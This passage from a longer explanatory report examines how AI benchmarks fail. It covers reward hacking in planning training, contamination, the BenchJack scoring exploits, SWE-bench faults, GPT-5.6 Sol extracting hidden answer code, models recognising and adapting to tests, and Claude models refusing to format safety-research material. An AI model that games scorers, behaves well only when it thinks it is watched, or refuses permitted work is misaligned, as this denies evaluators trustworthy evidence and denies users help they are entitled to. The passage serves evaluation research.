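Developers can raise a planning score by training a model on similar problems. In *ACPBench* (2024), a test with seven kinds of question about actions and plans, a model with 8 billion parameters matched much larger ones after training on the test's own tasks. Its score is still evidence that it can answer such questions, but weaker evidence of general planning ability than the same score from a model without this training.

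Zhang and colleagues studied this kind of training more closely. Their model, Qwen2.5-7B, translates an ordinary description of the problem into the formal language that planning programs use, and a conventional solver then looks for a plan. During training, the model gets a reward if the solver finds one.

However, the solver can check only the problem it receives, so a model can earn the reward by making the problem easier. In the three-block example, the model might include B on C in its translation of the goal but leave out A on B. The solver would then need only two actions, picking up B and stacking it on C, and would report success.

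Zhang and colleagues used a separate checker, which played no part in the training, to compare the translations with the original tasks. These are the average results on four PlanBench domains:

| Version of the model | Solver finds a plan | Solver finds a plan and the translation is faithful |
|---|---|---|
| Before training, with up to six attempts | 34.8% | 27.1% |
| Trained on solver success alone | 39.8% | 25.6% |
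| Trained with the full method | 70.8% | 66.3% |

Training on solver success alone raised the score by five points but didn't increase the share of tasks that the system really solved. Among the problems for which the solver found a plan, the share with an unfaithful translation rose from 22 to 36 per cent. This is a small example of Goodhart's law, and the researchers could detect it only because they measured the goal independently.

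In the full method, the same network also learns to predict whether the solver will succeed and to repair translations that fail. Only 6 per cent of its successes were unfaithful, even though the solver still provided the only feedback in training. Zhang and colleagues argue that a network trained on all three tasks has fewer shortcuts available. However, their comparisons don't show clearly how much each task contributes. A version without the predictor solved 13 per cent of renamed Blocksworld problems faithfully in one comparison, but what seems to be the same version solved none in another.

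The researchers tested whether the model had learned something more general by giving it three kinds of problem that it hadn't trained on. It solved 90 per cent of a set of logic puzzles, 48 per cent of trip-planning problems and 40 per cent of calendar problems. GPT-4o, reasoning step by step, solved 66, 8 and 34 per cent. The difference on calendar problems could easily be chance, but the other two are large and suggest that the training taught more than the conventions of Blocksworld. A comparison with Qwen before its training would have shown how much more it taught.

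All these PlanBench scores measure the model and the solver together. The same is true of GPT-5.4's higher scores in the study by La Malfa and colleagues. GPT-5.4 averaged 28 per cent on its own, but scored between 90 and 100 per cent in each domain when it could pass its translations to a planner. The higher scores are evidence that GPT-5.4 can describe a problem correctly, not that it can plan, though a user who wants a working plan may not care which part of the system found it.

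### Does a model use the abilities it has?

Every one of these tests states the goal in the question. A model that solves all the delivery problems in a benchmark can presumably find a route for medicine or for stolen goods, but its score doesn't show whether it would be willing to plan both. Planning ability affects how much a model could do to act on its values, but it doesn't affect what those values are.

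A closer approach to the question of values is to ask how much effort a model puts into a goal. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, a study led from Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago, define goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use its available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. They measure it as

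GD = (R − R₀) / (R* − R₀).

Here R is the model's average result, R₀ is the average result of acting at random, and R* is the best average result that the model's skills would allow. A model that makes full use of its skills scores 1, even if those skills are poor, and a model that does no better than chance scores 0.

In one of their tasks, the model has to build the tallest possible tower from two of several blocks. It isn't given the blocks' heights, but it can measure them any number of times. Each measurement has a typical error of 10 per cent, so one measurement of an 8-centimetre block is usually off by about 0.8 centimetres, while the average of 16 measurements is usually off by about 0.2 centimetres.

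To estimate R*, the researchers first gave the model the simpler task of estimating the height of one block. They recorded its errors and ran 10,000 simulations of a builder who makes errors of the same size and always picks the two blocks that seem tallest. Suppose that random choices give a tower of 15 centimetres on average, the simulated builder reaches 17, and the model reaches 16. The model's goal-directedness is then (16 − 15)/(17 − 15), or 0.5.

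In spring 2025, Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic on this task and three others, with up to five blocks. In the other three, the models had to divide blocks into two towers of similar height, sometimes while random events disturbed their actions and irrelevant text interrupted them. Most models were not fully goal-directed, often because they took too few measurements when measuring was only one part of a larger job. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Each model's goal-directedness was fairly consistent across tasks, and motivational prompts increased it only somewhat.

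This measure separates capability from propensity much better than an ordinary planning score, but it depends on the estimate of R*. If a model is also careless in the simpler task, researchers will underestimate its skill and overestimate its goal-directedness. For example, a model that takes only two measurements in both tasks could score 1. Researchers can also overestimate a model's skill and underestimate its goal-directedness, because the larger task may require a skill that none of the simpler ones tests, such as keeping track of several jobs at once. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) likewise warns that repeated failure may reflect a lack of ability rather than a lack of goals. It therefore combines tests of behaviour with probes that look for information about the goal in the model's internal activity.

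Even a perfect measure of this kind would show only how a model treats goals that others give it. A model could score 1 with any values, or with none beyond doing what the prompt asks. Such a score isn't always desirable either. Everitt and colleagues note that many ethical principles require only partial goal-directedness, since it is good to make money but not by fraud.

The 2024 interim report of an earlier project with a nearly identical title, *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Language Models*, gives an example. GPT-4o ran a simulated business and had to choose the most profitable decisions within a budget. It generally did much better than random choice, except in one task where the most profitable decisions were illegal and another where they went against the company's values. The report suggests that GPT-4o's training to avoid harm may have made it less willing to maximise profit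 by any means.

If so, these low scores are better evidence of what the model values than its high scores, because it gave up part of its assigned goal for something else. A researcher could check this by making the most profitable decisions legal while keeping the costs and profits the same. If GPT-4o then chose those decisions, that would show it could find them all along and had avoided them because they were illegal.

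## What happens to a benchmark once developers aim at it?

When developers compete on a benchmark, its scores can rise faster than the ability it is meant to measure. Test answers may end up in the training data, developers may train models on similar tasks or publish only their best results, and models may find ways to score points without doing the task. The best-documented cases come from tests of programming, where engineers can check whether a solution works. Tests of values face the same pressures but rarely allow such a check.

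### Answers in the training data

Contamination can happen unintentionally, because developers train models on text from the web, where benchmarks and their solutions are often public. *Why machines will still not rule the world* describes one way to detect it. Deng and colleagues hid one of the wrong options in multiple-choice questions and asked models to guess it. Some commercial models could, which suggests contamination, because knowing the subject hardly helps a model reproduce somebody else's wrong answer.

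Careful developers search their training data for test items. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026), for example, compared 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks, looking for identical passages, near-duplicates and tasks with similar meanings. A search for identical text alone misses paraphrased items, as *BAITBENCH* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work.

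Even a perfect filter for copied test items would miss new exercises that a developer writes in the style of a benchmark. A model that trains on them learns the conventions of the test along with some of the skill. *Training on the test task confounds evaluation and emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) argues that such training confounds both comparisons between models and claims about emergence, the apparently sudden arrival of an ability as models grow. The small model that trained on ACPBench's own tasks is a clear case, because a fair comparison with larger models would require giving them the same practice first.

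### Publishing the best of many results

Chatbot Arena is a website that ranks models by popular vote. A visitor enters a prompt, reads replies from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. Because visitors keep writing new prompts, developers can't train on a fixed list of answers.

But *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found other ways the ranking favoured some companies, according to *Why machines will still not rule the world*. Some companies privately tested many versions of a model and published only the best result. The site also showed proprietary models to visitors more often than open ones and removed fewer of them, which gave the proprietary developers more data about what voters like.

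Picking the best result can produce a sizeable lead by luck alone. Suppose a company tests ten equally good versions, and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points. On average, the highest of the ten scores will be about 15 points too high. This lead should vanish if the ranking counts only votes cast after the company picks a version. But a version that won because voters like long or friendly replies will keep its lead, since new voters have the same tastes.

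When testing is independent, developers can't choose which results are published. In February 2026 the team behind SWE-bench, a programming benchmark, ran the current models itself with one simple agent program. Willison (2026), in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*, welcomed this because AI companies like to cite the benchmark in their announcements and usually report their own scores. Independent runs can't remove contamination, though, as the history of SWE-bench shows.

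### Points without the work

In an agent benchmark, a model carries out a task on a computer and a program checks the outcome. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, built a tool called BenchJack that directs a coding agent to look for weaknesses in how such benchmarks are scored. On nine of the ten popular benchmarks they tried, it achieved near-perfect scores without solving a single task.

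It reported 219 flaws. Often the most damaging one was that the agent could interfere with the evidence the scorer relied on. Some benchmarks have even simpler faults. *Establishing Best Practices in Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* lists one in τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, where an agent could pass by doing nothing.

BenchJack's results show that these benchmarks can be cheated, but not that published scores came from cheating, since BenchJack was designed to cheat and could study the scoring code in advance. The same paper also reports a real case, in which the developers of IQuest-Coder-V1 claimed a score of 81.4 per cent on SWE-bench, but the model had copied roughly a quarter of its correct answers from the history of the software projects. Without those answers, its score would be about 61 per cent. The model might have solved some of those problems without copying,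 so its true score lies between the two.

Repairs worked well only where the basic design was sound. One round of fixes stopped nearly all the original exploits, but when BenchJack attacked again, the share of tasks it could exploit had fallen by more than half on only four benchmarks. Further rounds brought that share below 10 per cent on those four, and to zero on two of them. (Zero means that BenchJack found no further exploit, which a better attacker might.)

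### The rise and withdrawal of SWE-bench Verified

Each SWE-bench problem comes from a real issue in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the issue's description and the code from before the fix, and must write a change that passes tests it can't see. After the benchmark came out in 2023, OpenAI worked with software engineers to review 1,699 of the problems and kept 500 that seemed clear and fair. It published them in August 2024 as SWE-bench Verified, which soon became a standard entry in announcements of new models.

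By early 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in six months. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes OpenAI's investigation into whether the models or the test were responsible. At least six engineers examined each of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 82 of the problems (59.4 per cent). In 49, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need, such as a particular function name. In another 26, the tests checked for features that the description didn't mention.

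The 59.4 per cent applies only to these difficult problems. The 82 faulty ones are 16.4 per cent of the benchmark's 500 problems. If no model could pass them without inside knowledge, the highest honest score would be 83.6 per cent, and the leading models were already close to that.

Some models already knew parts of the benchmark. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't explicitly ask for, and the model's written reasoning mentioned both the parameter and the software version that had introduced it. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the benchmark. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems, and Gemini once did so given only a problem's ID. GPT-5 could see the solutions and might have given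 hints, so a second model checked for leaks and people reviewed the strongest examples.

The two faults made each other worse. A good programmer who had never seen the original fix would fail a test that required a name the task never mentioned, while a model that remembered the fix could pass. Further gains near the top of the ranking therefore depended increasingly on memory. This fits Goodhart's law because the score had been informative before, but the contamination may have come from ordinary collection of public code rather than an attempt to cheat. OpenAI didn't measure how many points the exposure added to scores.

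OpenAI makes some of the models that SWE-bench Verified ranked, so it wasn't a neutral judge of the benchmark. But it published its examples, and the research organisation Epoch AI also labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its website.

OpenAI stopped reporting the score in February 2026 and recommended a harder successor, SWE-bench Pro. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then reported an audit of SWE-bench Pro. AI agents and a researcher judged 200 of the tasks broken, human engineers judged 249 broken, and OpenAI withdrew its recommendation.

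By those counts, only 66 to 73 per cent of the tasks were sound. Even if the best model solved every sound task, at least 8 to 14 of its 80.3 points came from broken ones. Memory could explain those points, but some broken tasks also had tests so loose that an incomplete fix would pass. Neither audit rules out that models had become better at programming, but both show that a difference of a few points between two leading models was poor evidence of which was better.

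### Three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

Cheating can also leave a tester without a usable estimate. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, tried in June 2026 to measure the "50 per cent time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model with a horizon of two hours completes half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR used over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

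METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent program. In one task, for example, Sol extracted hidden code that gave away the expected answer. The estimate depended heavily on how METR counted such attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
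| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

If a model cheats, the tester doesn't learn whether it could have done the task honestly. Counting the attempt as a failure assumes it couldn't, which may underestimate the model, while counting it as a success may overestimate it. Leaving the attempt out avoids both assumptions, but doing so left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks. METR doesn't consider any of the three resulting figures robust. It used the long-term trend and other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, to judge that Sol wasn't far ahead of other leading models.

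The cheating is more informative about Sol's values than the time horizon is, because it is a propensity and METR observed it in Sol's behavior instead of asking about it in a questionnaire. METR cautions that the prompts and task wording may also affect how often a model cheats, so the rate describes Sol under those instructions.

### When a safety score measures capability

A safety test may also reward models simply for being more capable. A company could then train a larger model and present its higher score as progress on safety. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) is named after this practice and proposes a way to identify tests that allow it.

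They started with the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability tests, in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, and rescaled each test to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the scores that varies most between models. A model's capability score is

C = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂,

where each z is its rescaled score on one test and each w is the weight that the analysis gives to that test. This one number accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation in the 12 scores. Finally, the researchers computed the rank correlation between C and each safety score, with all safety scores arranged so that higher meant safer:

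| Test | What it covers | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral judgements | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| BBQ, disambiguated | Social bias, when the text gives the answer | 0.77 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Social stereotypes | 0.29 |
| BBQ, ambiguous | Social bias, when the text doesn't give the answer | −0.37 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding power-seeking and harm in text games | −0.50 |
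| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |

For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 0.675 with one another. ETHICS and TruthfulQA were thus at least as strongly correlated with general capability as a typical capability test. For ETHICS, this fits its makers' modest claim that it tests moral knowledge. A high TruthfulQA score is weak evidence of honesty, because a model that knows more will repeat fewer misconceptions whether or not it would lie.

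The sycophancy correlation, which Ren and colleagues describe as low, is strongly negative at −0.67. More capable models in the sample were more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear, so a company couldn't have raised this score just by building a more capable model.

If scores on a safety benchmark correlate highly with capability, a rising score alone doesn't show that a company has made its models safer. The benchmark may still measure more than capability, since the companies with the most capable models may also do the most safety training. Ren and colleagues recommend that the makers of safety benchmarks report the correlation.

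Later research supports part of this account. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), Desai, Truong and colleagues tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them about safety. Safety benchmarks described as measuring the same thing often ranked the models quite differently. This could mean that some of the benchmarks are invalid, or that a word such as "bias" covers several distinct properties.

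BBQ was a clearer problem. When a BBQ passage states which of two people forgot an appointment, a question about who forgot it mainly tests reading. Desai and colleagues found that model rankings by BBQ accuracy were closer to rankings on reasoning tests than to rankings on other bias tests. Yet companies often report no other bias benchmark when they release a commercial model. Ren and colleagues had already criticised Google DeepMind for presenting these disambiguated questions as a safety measure, although BBQ's makers included them only for comparison with the ambiguous ones.

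Whether a test tracks capability can also depend on how it is scored. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, examined R-Judge, in which a model reads records of what AI agents did and labels each one safe or unsafe. R-Judge's official score, F1, had a correlation of 0.76 with MMLU, a test of general knowledge. When models were scored instead by the share of safe records they labeled correctly, the correlation was only 0.16.

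F1 combines precision, the share of "unsafe" labels that are correct, with recall, the share of unsafe records that the model finds. Since 52.7 per cent of the records are unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" has a precision of 0.527 and a recall of 1, so

F1 = 2 × 0.527 × 1 / (0.527 + 1) = 0.69.

That is higher than the scores of five of the 21 models tested, all of which could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent. A developer could raise such a model's score by making it more likely to label any record unsafe.

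Correlations like these can't show whether any developer has trained a model on a value or bias test. That would take evidence like OpenAI's for SWE-bench Verified, such as a model reciting the questions or scoring lower on newly written questions of the same kind. Song and colleagues found that instruction tuning raised prosocial scores more consistently on questionnaires than in replies to users. Their comparisons show that training can change a questionnaire score without a matching change in replies, but not that anyone was aiming at the questionnaires.

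### Should companies compete on an alignment score?

When companies announce a new model, they usually lead with a table of coding and reasoning scores. *The missing column*, a blog post, argues that the table should include a score for alignment, meaning how reliably a model avoids lying, cheating and other unwanted behaviour. Anthropic's announcement of Claude Opus 4.7 included an alignment chart, but it was lower down the page and compared only Anthropic's own models. The post argues that even a crude score in the main table would make customers ask about alignment, researchers design better tests and companies compete to improve.

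The post also raises the main objection, Goodhart's law. Perhaps the best way to look good at coding is to be good at it, but a model could look aligned without being aligned. A company that games an alignment benchmark releases an unsafe model that looks safe, whereas gaming a coding benchmark means selling a model that codes worse than advertised. The post accepts this, but replies that the present arrangement doesn't rule out gaming either, because outsiders can't verify companies' private results. A public benchmark would at least let many people look for faults.

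The history of coding benchmarks partly supports both sides. BenchJack's near-perfect scores show that a system can look good at coding without solving anything, so the contrast with alignment is less sharp than the objection suggests. Public scrutiny also worked eventually, since anyone could examine the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and OpenAI found the faults. But this took 18 months, and the replacement OpenAI recommended was also faulty. In the meantime, programmers could at least notice when a model's code failed, whereas a user whose model hides a mistake may never find out, so a flawed alignment score could mislead people for longer.

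METR raises a related worry in its report on GPT-5.6 Sol. It found the model's open misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI would also detect more serious problems. If later models misbehaved much less, METR could become more concerned, since those models might have learned to avoid detection. Competition on an alignment score would reward both better behaviour and better concealment, and the score alone wouldn't distinguish the two.

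A more immediate problem with the proposal to average several tests into one number is that the ranking can depend on the weights. Wang, Han and colleagues measured how well models resist malicious instructions hidden in the material they work with, and how little of a harmful task they complete when asked. GPT-4o scored 0.90 and 0.47 on these tests, while Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.35 and 0.78. With equal weights, GPT-4o wins by 0.69 to 0.57. If the harmful-task test counts double, Llama wins by 0.64 to 0.61. A company could therefore try to improve its model's ranking by lobbying for different weights instead of changing the model.

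Reporting a separate score for each behaviour would avoid that problem and tell customers more. A company that uses a model to read emails from strangers needs to know how well the model resists hidden instructions, and gains little from an average that includes other risks. The scores would also be harder to game if an outside organisation ran the tests, kept the current questions private, and regularly replaced them, publishing the old ones for others to examine.

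## Can a score be trusted if the model recognises the test?

A model that recognises an ability test still has to solve the problems, so a high score remains fairly good evidence of ability. Recognition undermines a test of values more, because a model that behaves well only when it notices a test gets the same score as one that always behaves well. Leading models can often tell tests from ordinary use. In most experiments so far, recognising a test has changed their behaviour only modestly, but some recent models have changed their behaviour a lot, and not always in ways that make them look better.

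Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell tests from ordinary use. It can distort ability scores too, since a model may deliberately underperform (sandbagging) or use what it knows about tests to cheat. But knowing that it is being tested won't help a model work out a delivery route if it lacks the skill, whereas any model that knows how an honest assistant behaves can behave like one for the length of a test.

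An invented example shows how much a model's ability to recognise tests can weaken the evidence from them. One model never deceives its users. Another deceives them in 10 per cent of the cases it treats as real, and in none of those it treats as tests. If the second model recognises 80 per cent of tests, it has about a 13 per cent chance of completing 100 of them without deceiving anyone. Seeing no deception in 100 tests therefore multiplies the odds that a model is the honest one by about 7.5. If the second model recognises 99 per cent of tests, the same result multiplies the odds by only 1.1, and a tester would need about 2,000 tests to get evidence as strong as in the first case.

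A tester therefore needs to know whether a model can recognise the test, whether its output mentions being tested, and whether recognising the test changes its behaviour.

### How well models recognise tests

In 2025, Needham and colleagues made the first systematic measurement of how well language models recognise tests, according to *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026). They gave nine leading models 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. The highest AUROC was 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of a model working as an agent.

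AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen test transcript a higher "test" score than a randomly chosen transcript of real use, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The measure suits this purpose because it depends only on the order of the scores. The question "Is this a test?" may itself raise a model's scores, but if they rise equally for all transcripts, the AUROC stays the same.

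Li and colleagues built a newer benchmark with 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. Each of 12 models judged every transcript by answering up to five questions, such as whether an end user would use the output or an evaluator would score it. A transcript's score was the share of answers that indicated a test. The researchers chose the questions separately for each model, because a question that worked well for one sometimes worked poorly for another.

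The AUROC ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest model scored highest in each of the three commercial families. OpenAI's score rose from 0.78 to 0.83 and Google's from 0.76 to 0.87. Anthropic's lowest score came from Haiku, its small model, so size may explain some of that family's improvement. Four open models scored between 0.78 and 0.81.

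The mix of transcripts makes these figures look slightly better than they are. Chats made up 76 per cent of the test transcripts but only 56 per cent of those from real use, which included more programming sessions. A program that labelled every chat a test and everything else real use would already have an AUROC of about 0.60.

Li and colleagues also found that the results depend on which model wrote the replies in the transcripts. Six models judged real-use transcripts from one another, about 50 for each pairing, and every judge found those from Claude Opus 4.5 the least test-like. The writer explained 11.25 per cent of the variation in scores, although it should have explained none, since all the transcripts came from real use. If the real-use transcripts in a benchmark come mostly from Claude, any judge will find them easier to separate from tests and so will seem more aware.

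Replacing up to nine of the final messages with the judge's own didn't remove this bias. The researchers recommend using real-use transcripts from the judge's own model family, and they offer a statistical correction for cases where these aren't available. The range from 0.76 to 0.89 doesn't include that correction. The range shows that models do much better than chance, but small differences between their scores mean little.

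A model's answer can also depend on what the tester asks. GPT-5.4 read transcripts from a version of SWE-bench and from GDPval, a test built from real professional tasks. It usually identified the exchanges as tests when asked about their origin, but almost never said that the aim was to measure a model when asked about the motivation behind them. Both answers are reasonable, since a test can consist of useful work, but the difference makes it harder to say what the model "believes" about its situation.

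The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, has shown that testers can make tests much harder to recognise. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), the institute's researchers summarised tasks from records of their own work with the programming assistant Claude Code. Petri, the automated auditor that Tim also used, then simulated those tasks in a copy of Claude Code's working environment. Three Claude models saw a real and a simulated transcript side by side and had to say which was more likely to come from a test. Most did worse than chance, and the best, a preview of Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62 per cent of the time.

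The models were much better at recognising the test when the simulated task gave them an opportunity to sabotage safety research. Souly and colleagues therefore distinguish awareness that comes from the environment, such as an implausible reply from a tool, from awareness that comes from the task itself. Better simulation can reduce the first kind, but the second may be unavoidable in tests of dangerous behaviour, because models rarely do such high-stakes work in ordinary use.

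### What models say about being tested

Developers mostly measure evaluation awareness by how often a model's written reasoning mentions being tested. According to Li and colleagues, Anthropic's system card (the report a developer publishes with a model) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 shows that this rate rose from 20 to 80 per cent during training.

The trend continues in Anthropic's more recent cards. In May 2026, Anthropic reported "concerning hints" of evaluation awareness in Claude Opus 4.8. The next month, it called the rates in Claude Mythos 5 significant and found that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned tests significantly more often than earlier models. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American ones within a few months.

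Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study by the OpenAI researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen, who compared six models' behaviour in a safety test with their behaviour in similar situations from real, anonymised programming sessions. Depending on the model, the reasoning mentioned being tested in 57.0 to 83.7 per cent of test cases, but also in 4.6 to 23.5 per cent of real ones.

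These rates are a lower bound on recognition, because a model can recognise a test without writing anything about it. Models that don't write out their reasoning mention tests less than 1 per cent of the time, but Li and colleagues note that these models don't obviously behave as if they were unaware of being tested. Souly and colleagues recorded no mentions by GPT-5, but they had no access to its reasoning, where mentions could have appeared.

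Their two newest Claude models show how far recognition and mention can diverge. The Opus 4.5 preview was slightly better than Sonnet 4.5 at picking out tests when asked, but it brought up the possibility of a test less than half as often:

| Model | Mentions a test, without reasoning | Mentions a test, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 preview | 12.7% | 17.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.5% | 36.3% |

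Anyone who looked only at these rates would conclude that the newer model was less aware of being tested. The rates can also overstate how often a model believes it is being tested, because Souly and colleagues counted every mention of the possibility, even a hypothetical one, and models often went on to treat the situation as real.

If a model can control what it writes while reasoning, its not mentioning a test is even weaker evidence that it hasn't recognised one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 is among the best at this of the models the company has tested, and takes this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

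Researchers can look inside the network for signs that a model recognises a test without saying so. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) examined six open models of 7 to 49 billion parameters, using 16 pairs of prompts that differed in whether the model was talking to "a real user" or "an AI evaluator". The average difference in internal activity between the two kinds of prompt gave a direction, a pattern of activity that should be stronger in one situation than in the other.

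They then measured activity along this direction for ordinary chat prompts and for questions from an honesty test. At the best layer of each model, this activity separated the two with an AUROC above 0.7. Yet at least 93.9 per cent of each model's answers to the honesty test showed no sign of awareness that it was a test. The activity was also a poor predictor of which answers would show awareness. The correlation was never above 0.19, and in four of the six models an arbitrary direction did at least as well. The chat prompts and test questions differ in much besides their purpose, so the activity may partly reflect subject or style. But a model's internal activity can evidently distinguish tests from chats even when its answers show no awareness of being tested.

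Heidari and colleagues report, citing a 2026 Anthropic document, that an outside evaluator declined to judge whether a leading model was misaligned. The model mentioned being tested so often that the evaluator considered its own tests unreliable. That decision was reasonable if the model's record was clean, since the invented example shows how little a clean record means when the model is almost certain to recognise the test. It would have been less reasonable if the model had misbehaved, because misbehaviour in a recognised test still needs an explanation.

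### Whether behaviour changes

Researchers can check whether recognition affects behaviour by suppressing the model's internal signal that it is being tested, then repeating the test. Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4.6 and reported "modest increases" in certain forms of misbehaviour, as quoted in the blogger thezvi's post *Claude Opus 4.6*. He agrees that recognition wasn't distorting the results much yet, but predicts that later models will get better at recognising tests and mention it less.

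In *Evaluation Awareness*, hugobowne summarises Anthropic's results for Claude Mythos Preview. Internal measurements indicated that the model was aware of being tested in about 29 per cent of the test scenarios. Suppressing the signal of this awareness made the model more willing to cooperate with misuse and with harmful system prompts, but had limited effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation. Even with the signal suppressed, the model misbehaved less than Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 did normally. If the suppression was thorough, recognising the test therefore probably doesn't explain all of the model's improvement over those two.

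These experiments are hard to interpret because the suppressed signal may represent more than the idea of a test. It may also represent suspicion that a request is a trick or that the user means harm. Suppressing it could then make the model more helpful to criminals, even if recognising a test has no effect on the model's behaviour. A comparison with suppressing an unrelated signal of the same strength would rule out general damage to the model as the cause, but it wouldn't separate recognition of a test from a broader suspicion that something is wrong.

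Heidari and colleagues instead strengthened the signal. The four models they tried then showed awareness of being tested more openly in their answers, and their ratings for this rose by 0.2 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3. The signal therefore affects what models write about tests. The rating doesn't measure whether the models also became more honest.

A simpler method is to tell the model that somebody is watching. Fadelli, in *AI models can answer differently when told they are being watched*, describes an experiment by Ray, Srivastava and colleagues with ten models and 32 values. In everyday dilemmas, the models chose between following a rule and expressing a value, such as sympathy, that the rule required them to set aside. On average, models followed the rule more often when told that their answers might be monitored, by about 5 to 50 percentage points depending on the model.

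A large gap means that one score can't describe how much a model values sympathy. It doesn't mean that the model behaves worse when unmonitored, because in this experiment the unmonitored choice was often the more sympathetic one. About a quarter of the variation in the gaps came from particular pairings of model and value, so a model could be steady on one value and changeable on another. But the researchers worded the rule differently for each value, so they couldn't fully separate the effect of the value from that of the wording.

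peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, tried something similar with a programming task that gives the model an obvious opportunity to cheat. In some runs, the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour:

| Model | Cheats without the line | Cheats with the line |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
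| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

The newer model might have taken the line as a hint that the tester disapproved of shortcuts. Either way, its score depended heavily on one sentence. Across a benchmark of similar traps, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10 per cent of runs, compared with about 30 per cent for the next best model, Claude Opus 5.5. But Fable 5.2 did cheat on an ordinary programming benchmark task with flawed scoring that nobody had designed as a trap. peralice concludes that it exploits weak scoring about as often as Opus 5.5 does, and has improved mainly at avoiding recognisable traps. peralice spent a couple of days on the work and calls the results very tentative.

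Recognition can also make a model look worse. In the OpenAI study, all six models did worse in the test than in comparable real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. The test measured whether a model respects warnings, and the result depended on what the model thought the test was for:

| Model's guess about the purpose | Success |
|---|---|
| Respecting warnings (correct) | 61.3% |
| Resisting malicious instructions | 22.8% |
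| All attempts | 46.1% |

A model that thinks somebody has planted false instructions has a good reason to ignore a warning, so many of these failures may reflect caution rather than carelessness. The guesses might also have differed between easy and hard cases, and Hsu and Arnesen say they could match tests with real cases only approximately. Still, the study gives some reason not to take failures in a recognised test at face value. Li and colleagues give another: a model may behave badly in a simulation because it knows that nobody will get hurt.

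Souly and colleagues tested four models for sabotage and found none. An automated grader flagged some cases, but human reviewers found that these were false alarms. Because the models could recognise the sabotage scenarios as tests, this result is weaker evidence than a similar result on tasks they could not recognise as tests. The researchers acknowledge that a model might sabotage research only when it is confident it won't be caught.

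They also offer a partial defence of their tests. If a model becomes suspicious because a task is unusually sensitive, the same task would also make it suspicious in real use, so its behaviour in the test would still be a fair guide to its behaviour in use. This defence applies only to tasks that resemble real ones, and it doesn't help when the model recognises the test because the environment is unrealistic.

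One of their results did carry over to real work, although the evidence is anecdotal. Sonnet 4.5 and the Opus 4.5 preview often refused to help with safety research that they considered inappropriate. While preparing the report, a researcher asked Sonnet 4.5 to help format some descriptions of the test scenarios. It refused on the grounds that the research involved deception or harmful capabilities.

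### Models that differ only outside the test

Better tests can reduce recognition, but there is also an argument that no behavioural test could be enough. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, asks whether a tester could ever identify a model's alignment from its behaviour in a test, and concludes that under certain assumptions this is impossible. The assumptions are:

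1. The tester observes the model in only a finite set of situations.
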